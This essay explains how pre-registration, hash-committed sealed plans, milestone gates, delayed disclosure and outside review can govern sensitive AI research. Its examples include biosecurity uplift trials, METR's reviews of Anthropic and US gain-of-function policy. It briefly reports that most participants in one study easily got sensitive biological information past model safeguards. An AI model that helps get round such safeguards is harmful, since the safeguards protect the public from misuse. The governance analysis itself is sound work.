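# Pre-registration, staged milestones, delayed disclosure and outside review for sensitive AI research

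## What counts as sensitive AI research, and the four controls

Sensitive AI research is AI research whose plans, methods or results could help someone cause serious harm. Companies, universities and governments all do it, and much of it is not officially secret. Other people usually catch errors in scientific work by reading the published plan, looking at the data and repeating the experiment. If the plan and data would also help an attacker, publishing them does damage, but withholding them leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the work was sound, or even whether it took place as described.

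Four controls address parts of this problem. Researchers can commit to a plan before they know the results (pre-registration), agree in advance on points where the project must stop unless it meets stated conditions (milestone gates), hold back some or all of a result for a time (delayed disclosure), and let people with no stake in the project examine it (outside review). Researchers in other fields, including medicine and computer security, used these controls before AI researchers did.

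### Why some results are dangerous to share

Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons is the clearest example of sensitive AI research, because the test has to resemble the work itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 without, and with so few finishers the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems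 to solve on a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both findings can be right, since answering a hard question about a virus and handling cells at a bench are different skills. Both studies tested models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. A health agency could use findings like these to see where safeguards would matter, but a would-be attacker could use them to see which steps a model can help with.

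Finding software flaws with AI agents raises the same difficulty, with less time to deal with it. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading their output. When an agent finds a flaw, the software's maintainer needs its report to fix the problem, but an intruder could use the same report until the fix arrives. For flaws that people find, the norm in computer security is "coordinated disclosure," in which the finder tells the software's maker before telling the public. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, points out that this norm depends on someone being able to fix the problem. Nobody can patch the human visual system against realistic fake video, so it is unclear whom the inventor of a better faking method should warn.

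Methods that speed up AI development may cause harm indirectly, by bringing forward every later capability, including dangerous ones, for whoever learns the methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models took fewer than eight high-end chips' worth of computing to develop. If so, a small group could rework many such ideas once it knew them, though Scher adds that proving an idea at full scale takes much more computing. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from the premise that premature superintelligence endangers humanity. Readers who doubt that premise will see these methods mostly as trade secrets, which makes this example more contested than biology or software flaws.

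All of this is dual-use research, meaning research that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Because so much knowledge fits that term, US policy on the life sciences has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues quote this definition in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* and argue that evaluators of these models should ask what a model enables people to do, rather than rely on lists of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but they miss anything new and can leave people feeling safer than they are. The same reasoning applies to AI research in general. What a stranger could do with a project's output is a better guide to its sensitivity than its subject heading.

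Nick Bostrom (2011) named the underlying risk in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because showing that something is possible may be all a capable rival needs. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which already published facts are potent.

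These differences determine how well withholding works. Cutting a sequence or a piece of attack code from a paper deals with a data hazard fairly well, but it does much less about an idea hazard. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) withheld their methods when they announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, but every skilled codebreaker now knew that there was something to find. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

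### Open, confidential, sensitive and classified

People often use "secret" for several conditions that differ in who imposes them and why.

| Condition | Reason for the limit | Who decides | Who may see the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | The authors, within the terms of their funder and publisher | Anyone |
| Commercially confidential | A competitor would gain | The company | Staff, and outsiders whom the company admits under contract |
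| Sensitive but unclassified | Someone could use it to cause serious harm | The researchers, their institution, funder or company, sometimes with government advice | Whomever those parties admit, such as reviewers or people who can make repairs |
| Classified | A government judges that release would harm national security | Officials with legal authority | People with a security clearance and a need to know |

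Classified research has the firmest boundary because a government has formally made its contents secret. In the United States, Partnership on AI notes, only officials with the training and legal authority may release them. An official must normally act before information becomes classified, but Scher notes that the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default. US law also restricts some unclassified work, so researchers can't always publish it freely.

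No single body decides whether sensitive but unclassified work can be published, and practice varies between projects. In the virus-making trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Nothing in the paper suggests that the funders biased the decision, but their presence meant the board was not fully independent.

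Observers most easily confuse sensitivity with commercial confidentiality, because a company can cite sensitivity when it is acting to protect commercial information. One of Partnership on AI's failure scenarios is a firm that adopts a very restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility and uses it to protect intellectual property. Bostrom's scheme has separate headings for information that strengthens an enemy and information that strengthens a business rival. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also treats information hazards and commercial confidentiality as distinct constraints in its proposed four-level "disclosure ladder".

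Commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can be hard to separate in practice. The AI developer Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact it. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, because those developers are Anthropic's competitors, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who shares Scher's worry. Readers of the published text cannot tell how much weight each reason carried. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

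### The four controls

Pre-registration means recording a study's questions, methods and planned analysis before anyone knows its results. It guards against researchers, knowingly or not, trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If the plan itself is dangerous, a sealed registration can prove the plan's date without revealing its contents. One way to do this is with a hash commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the document.

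AI research needs pre-registration more than most fields do, because rerunning an experiment can take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, used a simulation to test whether an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported a single combination could have "shown" either. Scher uses "pre-registration" to mean that developers submit research plans to an authority, which screens out forbidden work before it starts, whereas researchers under Vaccaro's scheme commit themselves to a plan without needing permission.

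A milestone gate is a point, set in advance, at which a project may continue only if it meets stated conditions. It guards against continuing a project just because it has begun, even as its risks grow. It also makes it harder for the team to redefine how much risk is acceptable once the project has reached that level.

The exact wording of the condition matters a great deal. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment on US pathogen policy, the think tank Institute for Progress asked for numerical thresholds where possible. It cited as a model an existing rule that counts a strain of Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds, as virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on a standard test in day-old chicks. AI has few measures this precise. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that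 catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When competent people can disagree about whether a project has met the condition, whoever decides has considerable power.

Delayed disclosure means withholding some or all of a result until a set date or until a condition is met, such as a repair being completed. It guards against attackers learning of a weakness before defenders can act on it. Announcing the date beforehand also commits the researchers to disclosing the result eventually, unlike an open-ended delay.

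Outside review is assessment by people who are not part of the project and do not depend on its success. It guards against insiders approving their own work, which is a greater risk when secrecy keeps the work from other readers who might have objected.

Review of this kind can change what a reader should believe. When METR (2026) examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Such checks seem to be rare in published safety work. Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. The sample is small and had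 only one coder, but the upper bound of Navaie's confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is about 28 per cent.

### How the controls form a loop

The controls do more together than apart, and they fit together in a natural order:

1. The team writes down its questions, methods and stopping conditions and registers the plan, sealed if need be.
2. At each gate, people named in advance compare the project with those conditions and either let it continue or stop it.
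3. The team reports its result within the restricted group, along with every departure from the plan.
4. Outside reviewers who can see both the plan and the evidence judge whether the result holds and what harm its release could do.
5. Someone with the authority to do so decides what to release, to whom and when. The choice may be a full paper, a summary, a private warning to the people who can make repairs, or nothing for now.
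6. The team revises its plan in the light of the review, registers the new version and begins again.

"Closed loop" describes this arrangement and is not the name of an established programme. It is a loop because each review shapes the next plan, and closed because plans, results and reviews stay within a restricted group until someone decides to release them. No known programme combines all four controls for AI research. Hong and colleagues combined registration with a board that ruled on publication, and METR's assessments combine deep access with negotiated redaction. Among proposals, Navaie's code includes independent verification and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify an international halt includes registering plans and pre-publication review, in which an authority checks a manuscript before release.

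Removing any one control weakens the others. Reviewers who never saw the original plan cannot know whether the team changed a milestone gate. A sealed plan that no outsider opens proves only that a document existed on a certain date. The controls are also weaker when the same people fund, run and review the project, because each round of review will tend to confirm the last.

### What the controls are not

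Controls on research limit what a team may investigate and who learns the results, while controls on use limit what people can do with a finished model, through filters that refuse dangerous requests or rules about who may have an account. Anthropic and OpenAI applied both kinds to their cryptographic discovery, restricting access to the findings and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. Neither kind is enough alone, because guarding a model does little good once its makers have published the attack, and keeping a method secret protects nobody if any customer can get the model to rediscover it. Research can also test controls on use. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information out of models despite the safeguards.

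Ordinary journal peer review differs in its timing and in the reviewers' powers. An editor sends a finished manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether it is sound and interesting enough to print. They usually see only what the authors chose to include, and they cannot stop the experiment because it is already over. It is also not normally their job to ask whether a correct result is safe to publish.

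*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim about an advanced model and assign it to one of three disclosure tiers. Claims backed by public evidence would count as fully supported. If access to the evidence is controlled, a confidential panel would check that the material is sensitive enough to justify the restriction. Claims in the most restricted tier could appear as context, but a paper could not rest its main empirical finding on them.

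## Registering a research plan that cannot be made public

Pre-registration can stop researchers from fitting the hypothesis to the result, and it can let an authority refuse a plan before work begins. A scheme that does one may fail to do the other.

If a team puts the plan for a dangerous experiment in a sealed, dated envelope, readers can later check the prediction, but nobody has a chance to object before the experiment is run. A government office could instead read every plan in confidence and turn down the dangerous ones, as it might under Scher's proposal. But if the office lets teams amend their plans without keeping a record, or if nobody compares the plan with the finished paper, readers still can't tell whether the team predicted its result.

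In Hong and colleagues' virus-making trial, an ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment to it, and a separate public registry, AsPredicted, held the dated plan.

### What registration has changed in open science

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether a trial has succeeded. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. None of the earlier teams had entered their trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, while all of the later teams had.

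The later trials also hint at how registration might have made the difference. In 12 of the 25, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their headline measure after seeing the data, they could have reported a success in almost half of the trials.

The comparison still can't isolate registration as the cause, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the Institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no shift towards tougher comparisons, since 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so registration could have affected what those teams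 reported but not how they first designed their trials.

Psychologists have gone further with Registered Reports. In this format, a journal's reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects data, and the editor promises to publish the result, whatever it is, if the authors follow the plan. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

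Some of that gap could reflect which studies people submit, since researchers who repeat an old experiment because they doubt it may favour the format. But the preprint of *An Excess of Positive Results* still gives a figure of 50 per cent for Registered Reports when direct replications are excluded. The format also fixes the plan, exposes it to criticism while the team can still improve it, and keeps journals from rejecting papers for dull results. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

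Parapsychology offers an unusual check, because most scientists think the effects it studies, such as extrasensory perception, do not exist. If they are right, honest tests at the usual threshold should come out positive about 5 per cent of the time. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers from a parapsychology journal, found that 8.4 per cent of tests were positive in papers that used the registered format and 28.4 per cent in the rest. Here too authors chose their own format, but the registered figure is close to the 5 per cent expected by chance.

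Registration may achieve less without a journal's review and promise to publish. Researchers compared 193 psychology studies that had ordinary pre-registrations with 193 similar studies that had none, and found almost the same share of positive results, at 69 and 68 per cent. The registered studies had larger samples. This matters for secret work because a sealed plan that nobody reviews in advance is more like an ordinary pre-registration than a Registered Report.

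### Embargoed registration

The simplest way to keep a registered plan private is an embargo. OSF, a widely used research registry, lets a team register its plan and hide it for up to four years, according to the guide *Create a Preregistration*. Nobody can edit the plan once it is registered, and the team can give reviewers a private link to it. The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, began closing the site's project workspaces in November 2026 but is keeping embargoed registrations.

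An embargo suits a team worried about competitors better than one worried about attackers. The registry stores the plan on its server, so the team has to trust the registry's staff and security. The plan also becomes public on a set date, whether or not the danger has passed. A team can withdraw a registration, but OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s* explain that its basic details remain public.

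That remaining trace helps readers because it stops a failed prediction from vanishing, but having to make the plan public can discourage researchers from registering. When OSF's managers introduced time limits, Rebecca Willén objected in the discussion thread *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* (2015) that one year was too short. She doubted that her supervisors would have let her register at all without a promise that the plan could stay private for as long as the team wanted.

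### Sealed registration with a hash

A hash commitment, unlike an embargo, doesn't require the team to hand its plan to anyone. The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Himmelstein notes in *Satoshi Village* that with current technology nobody can make two files that share a string under SHA-256, a standard hash function. In 2014, Benjamin Carlisle, then a doctoral candidate in biomedical ethics, proposed using this method to date the planned outcomes of medical trials, according to Retraction Watch's *Plagiarism concerns raised over popular blockchain paper on catching misconduct* (2016).

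With a random value added for secrecy, the procedure has five steps:

1. The team finishes its plan and saves it as a file. From then on, even a changed comma would give a different hash.
2. A computer generates a long random value, *r*, of a fixed length such as 256 bits.
3. The team computes *c* = H(*r* || plan), where H is the hash function and || means that the plan follows directly after *r*.
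4. The team publishes *c* somewhere with a date that outsiders can trust, such as a public registry or the Bitcoin blockchain, and keeps *r* and the plan secret.
5. Later the team reveals *r* and the plan, either to everyone or only to reviewers, who repeat the calculation and check that they get *c*.

A good commitment is both hiding and binding. Hiding means that people who lack *r*, including attackers, can learn practically nothing about the plan from *c*. Binding means that the team cannot, in practice, find a different plan and random value that produce the same *c*, so it can't swap its prediction for a better one. The fixed length of *r* matters for binding because without it, a team could later pretend that the plan's opening words were part of the random value.

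The hash alone may not hide the plan. Although nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, an outsider can hash guesses and check whether any result matches. Research plans often follow a template, and someone who knows the field might narrow the possibilities to 100 models, 100 tasks and 100 methods, or a million candidate plans. An ordinary computer can hash about a million short texts in a second, so the outsider could test them all almost at once. With a 256-bit random value *r* in front of the plan, the outsider would have to try each candidate with more than 10^77 possible values of *r*, which is far too many to test.

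A valid commitment proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the experiment came afterwards. In medicine, it would be hard to hide that a trial had started before its plan was registered, because trials take years and leave records. An AI experiment can take only hours, so a team could run it first and commit to a "prediction" later the same day.

Public random numbers can narrow this gap. Hong and colleagues assigned participants to groups using fresh random values published by a US government service, and they registered in advance the times from which they would take those values. An AI team could likewise use a value published after the sealing date to select its test questions from a large pool. The team could not have known the exact test beforehand, though it could still have practised on the whole pool.

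### Sealing many plans and opening one

The main loophole is that a team can seal as many plans as it likes and open only those whose predictions came true. Suppose it seals 20 plans to test for effects that do not exist, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the team could reveal that plan with a genuine date and a valid hash. A less scrupulous team can guarantee a success by sealing one plan that predicts a model will help novices and another that predicts it won't, then opening whichever turns out right.

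The remedy is for the registry to keep a public, numbered list of each team's sealed plans, with a due date for each. By that date, the team would have to publish the plan, show it to reviewers who publicly confirm that they have seen it, or explain why it abandoned the work. A team that claimed to have lost *r* would have to list the plan as unopened, since otherwise teams could avoid these requirements just by claiming to have lost it.

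Readers could then judge a success against the number of attempts. One positive result from 20 plans is what chance would produce on average. To keep the risk of any false positive across all 20 near 5 per cent, the team could set the threshold for each test at 0.25 per cent.

A team could evade the count by lodging seals under several names or on several sites, so journals and reviewers would have to ignore any seal from outside the agreed registry. A rival might also infer from a sudden run of new seals that a laboratory had found something promising. If that is a serious worry, reviewers could hold the count and publish it when the project ends.

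### Pre-registering AI experiments

AI researchers have only recently begun to argue for registration as a general rule. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, proposed making it compulsory so that policymakers could tell reliable findings about AI from noise. They noted that AI conferences did not require it, and that workshops on pre-registration at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 had drawn few submissions compared with the main conference. Vaccaro wrote a registration template for experiments in which AI models replace human subjects.

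Both proposals treat registration as public, which is a problem when the exact wording of a prompt is the dangerous part. A team could publish some of the template and seal the rest. The left column below comes from the template, and the right column is a suggested division between published and sealed material for sensitive work.

| What the team must fix | Publish or seal |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, the date of access, and settings such as randomness and length limits | Publish, unless the model itself is secret |
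| The full text of every prompt | Seal if the prompts draw out dangerous material |
| How many prompts and which models the team tried in pilots | Publish |
| The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Publish where the outcome can be described safely |
| The version and instructions of any model that grades the answers | Publish the version; seal instructions that contain dangerous answers |
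| How to treat refusals and malformed answers | Publish |

Small changes in these details can alter the result. "GPT-4" isn't a precise enough name because a company may offer several versions and change how they behave over time. The number of pilots matters because a team that tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the answer it wanted. Vaccaro does not treat such piloting as misconduct, but readers need to know about it. A team that wants to show that a result holds across several models or prompts has to list them all in advance and report them all afterwards.

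Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as stand-ins for people, doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro sees that low cost as the reason to register. Rerunning a team's published code, which other critics consider a sufficient check, won't reveal the versions that the team discarded. The strongest objection is that a dishonest team can explore first, register later and lie about its pilots. Vaccaro concedes this and argues only that a written record makes lying riskier. Even that deterrent is weak for sealed plans unless a reviewer can inspect the project's logs.

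### A registered trial of AI help in the laboratory

The virus-making trial shows what registration can do for a sensitive AI question. Early in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a trial co-author's essay for METR (2026). Nobody knew whether that knowledge would help a beginner in the lab. The research group Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions.

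Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before they knew which participants had used AI. The people who judged the samples did not know either.

The researchers also list the changes they made to the trial along the way. On the second day they added an easier pipetting standard so that more people could move on. After the trial they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They set this lower threshold before learning who was in which group, so they could not have known whom it would favour. They also replaced one statistical test with one that suits small numbers.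 Participants with AI gained access to two newer models during the study.

AI made no significant difference on the registered outcome, but other results looked better for it. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others. That difference fell just short of significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, points to a positive trend. A team without a registered outcome could have presented any of these as its main finding. Because the plan was public, readers can treat the cell-culture result as a lead for another study.

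However, registration could not make the trial more informative. When Hong and colleagues chose its size, they expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. An analysis they devised after seeing the data suggests that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

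The trial's registration, analysis plan and code are all public. The paper's data statement lists nothing as withheld, though it doesn't specify whether outsiders may read the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers did not need a sealed plan because they had removed most of the danger from the experiment itself, by using harmless stand-ins for a dangerous virus and splitting the work into tasks that did not join up into a single procedure. They acknowledge that the results therefore show less about what a real attacker could do. A team that tested the real procedure would learn more but would have to keep far more secret.

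### Exploratory work

Many researchers object that their most important discoveries come from exploration, which nobody can plan. Vaccaro accepts this but answers that registration allows exploration as long as researchers label the results as exploratory. A surprising result that holds up in a second, registered test is also more convincing than one they present as expected from the start. The template also allows staged plans, with rules for adapting the work. A team might state, for example, that it will switch to harder questions if a model answers more than 90 per cent of the pilot questions correctly.

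Some findings need no registered prediction. If an AI agent finds a flaw in a program and the maintainer can reproduce it, the flaw is real however the team found it. Registration matters once the team reports a rate, such as the agent finding flaws in a third of programs, because the rate depends on which programs and attempts the team counted.

This answer works for honest reporting but not for screening. An authority can't assess a discovery that the team doesn't foresee, and a label added afterwards doesn't reduce the danger. For open-ended work, a team can instead register the limits of its search: which systems it will probe, which capabilities it will not try to draw out, and what findings will make it stop and ask for a review.

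## Milestones at which a project may be stopped

A team that lists in advance the findings that would make it stop still needs someone with the power to stop it. A complete milestone gate has four parts. For a team training an AI agent to find software flaws, they might be:

- **Measurement:** the share of 50 unfamiliar programs that the agent breaks into without help.
- **Threshold:** 10 per cent, fixed before training starts.
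- **Decision-maker:** three security specialists from outside the team.
- **Consequence:** training stops until the team has moved the model to computers with no internet connection.

A milestone needs a threshold set in advance, because otherwise a team whose agent reaches 12 per cent can decide afterwards that the worrying figure was 15. It also needs a stated consequence for crossing that threshold, or the specialists can only express concern.

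A project continues after a progress report unless somebody objects, so the report is not a gate. Funders can withhold an instalment, but they usually pay on a set date or when the team delivers promised work. A project can therefore keep its funding by delivering everything it promised, even if it is becoming more dangerous.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious technology for the US military, comes closer. It commonly divides a programme into phases, sets technical targets for each, and makes a "go or no-go" decision about which teams continue. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, left a list of questions for judging proposals, including what the midterm and final exams will be. Those exams usually test whether the technology works. If DARPA's target were an agent that could break into 40 per cent of test programs, a team whose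 agent broke into 60 per cent would pass easily, although it would have failed the hazard gate above long before. DARPA could add a hazard measure to the same decision, since its managers already have the authority to end a project.

### US oversight of dangerous biological research

US policy on research with dangerous pathogens has the most developed checkpoints for stopping hazardous projects. In 2012, after a dispute over two bird flu papers, the government told federal agencies to review any project they funded that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role in the reviews. Guidance in 2017 added a review by the funding department for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

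A review panel at the Department of Health and Human Services considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The experiments may have been justified, so the approvals alone don't show that the panel was lax. But the panel saw only what funding agencies referred to it, so an agency that read the definition of research needing review narrowly could keep a project from being reviewed.

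In May 2024 the government combined these rules in a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*). On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

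The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy forbids federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely follow those of 2012, but the policy no longer relies on a list of pathogens. Work that only might produce one of the outcomes can receive funding after a new national board reviews it to make sure it falls outside the forbidden category.

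| Point in the project | Who reviews the work | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team applies for money | The lead researcher, who states in writing whether the work could be dangerous; if so, a committee of at least five experts at the institution joins the analysis | The team changes the plan, or the institution certifies the application and submits it |
| While an agency considers funding | The agency, and the national board if the work could be dangerous | The board makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides |
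| During the work | The lead researcher continuously; the institution's committee at least once a year for projects that went to the board | The researcher halts the work if the risk rises, and reports within 24 hours if it may have entered the forbidden category |
| Before publication | The journal, if it chooses | Editors may apply stricter review than usual |

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The threshold is much less definite than these penalties, because research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood".

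Once the work is under way, the gate depends heavily on researchers noticing and reporting problems. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous, but even a truthful statement can't include unexpected results that come months later.

The new system's board was due by 18 October 2026, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist. Wrongly stopping research also does harm. Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

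The policy's largest gap for AI is that it does not forbid purely computational work unless the work involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. A team could train a model to design a more transmissible virus, and the policy would apply only once somebody proposed to make the virus. A White House group is to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

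### The if-then approach

An agency can decide at set milestones whether to continue each project it funds, but dangerous abilities may emerge from many projects at once. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee, recommends that the US Defense Department and AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy that would tie official action to developments across the field.

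In the committee's "if-then" examples, the "then" is usually closer examination rather than a restriction. If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and how severely viruses harm their hosts, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that harm. If developers build models that infer from genetic data how pathogens spread, officials should watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens. The committee also wanted thresholds that would trigger risk assessment and mitigation, but its recommendation does not tie specific restrictions to specific capabilities.

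The approach starts with data because training biological models requires large, reliable datasets. Officials can therefore identify a risk from a new dataset before anyone has trained a dangerous model on it, rather than waiting to test the finished model.

The committee also said that officials should assess the risk of bioweapons if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", but this condition is harder to apply. The committee found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. About six months later, in September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, with a known virus as their template. Most of the designs they tested failed, so someone has to be given the job of judging whether such a result counts as "predictably".

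*From capability uplift to capability governance* adds the missing consequences in a table that pairs each development with a question and a response. For example, if AI agents can turn a broad biological goal into a series of laboratory steps, evaluators should find out whether the agents can also order materials or control instruments. The suggested responses include requiring a person to approve any action outside the computer and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter.

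### Gates that AI companies set for themselves

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps the company was already taking. One is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable yet) to help build its successors. The wait starts when training ends, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). It is meant to slow a cycle in which each model quickly helps to produce a better one.

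Of the four parts of a gate, the wait clearly has a consequence, because capabilities research with the new model must pause. Anthropic itself judges whether the model advances the frontier, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. After 14 days the company can use the model for that research without it having to meet a safety threshold, though the company can choose to hold it back. The wait is therefore a delay rather than a full gate, although testers could use the time to find a reason to stop.

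Amodei recommended that the industry wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified outside agency able to extend the wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both waits in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the median delay to full automation of AI research would be about two weeks. The longer wait would add about two months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

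Anthropic's postponement of its next model is closer to a true gate. The company moved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Pretraining therefore depends on a condition as well as a date, but Anthropic sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

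In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that several companies agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. No developer would go past the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The pause would last as long as the safety work took, rather than for a fixed period.

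However, perplexity per token depends on how a model splits text into fragments, called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. A simple comparison would therefore put Anthropic closer to the limit than it really is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit while that stage made its model considerably more dangerous.

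### What several gates catch together

Since any single gate will miss some hazards, it is natural to add more. Suppose that 1,000 projects contain a serious hazard and each gate catches 70 per cent of the hazards that reach it. The first gate misses 300, the second 90, the third 27 and the fourth about 8. In general, the share that four such gates catch is

1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.9919, or about 99.2 per cent.

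This calculation assumes that the gates fail independently, so that a hazard that gets past one gate is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If all four gates use the same test and the same reviewers, a hazard that gets past the first will probably get past the rest, and the four together may catch little more than 70 per cent of hazards.

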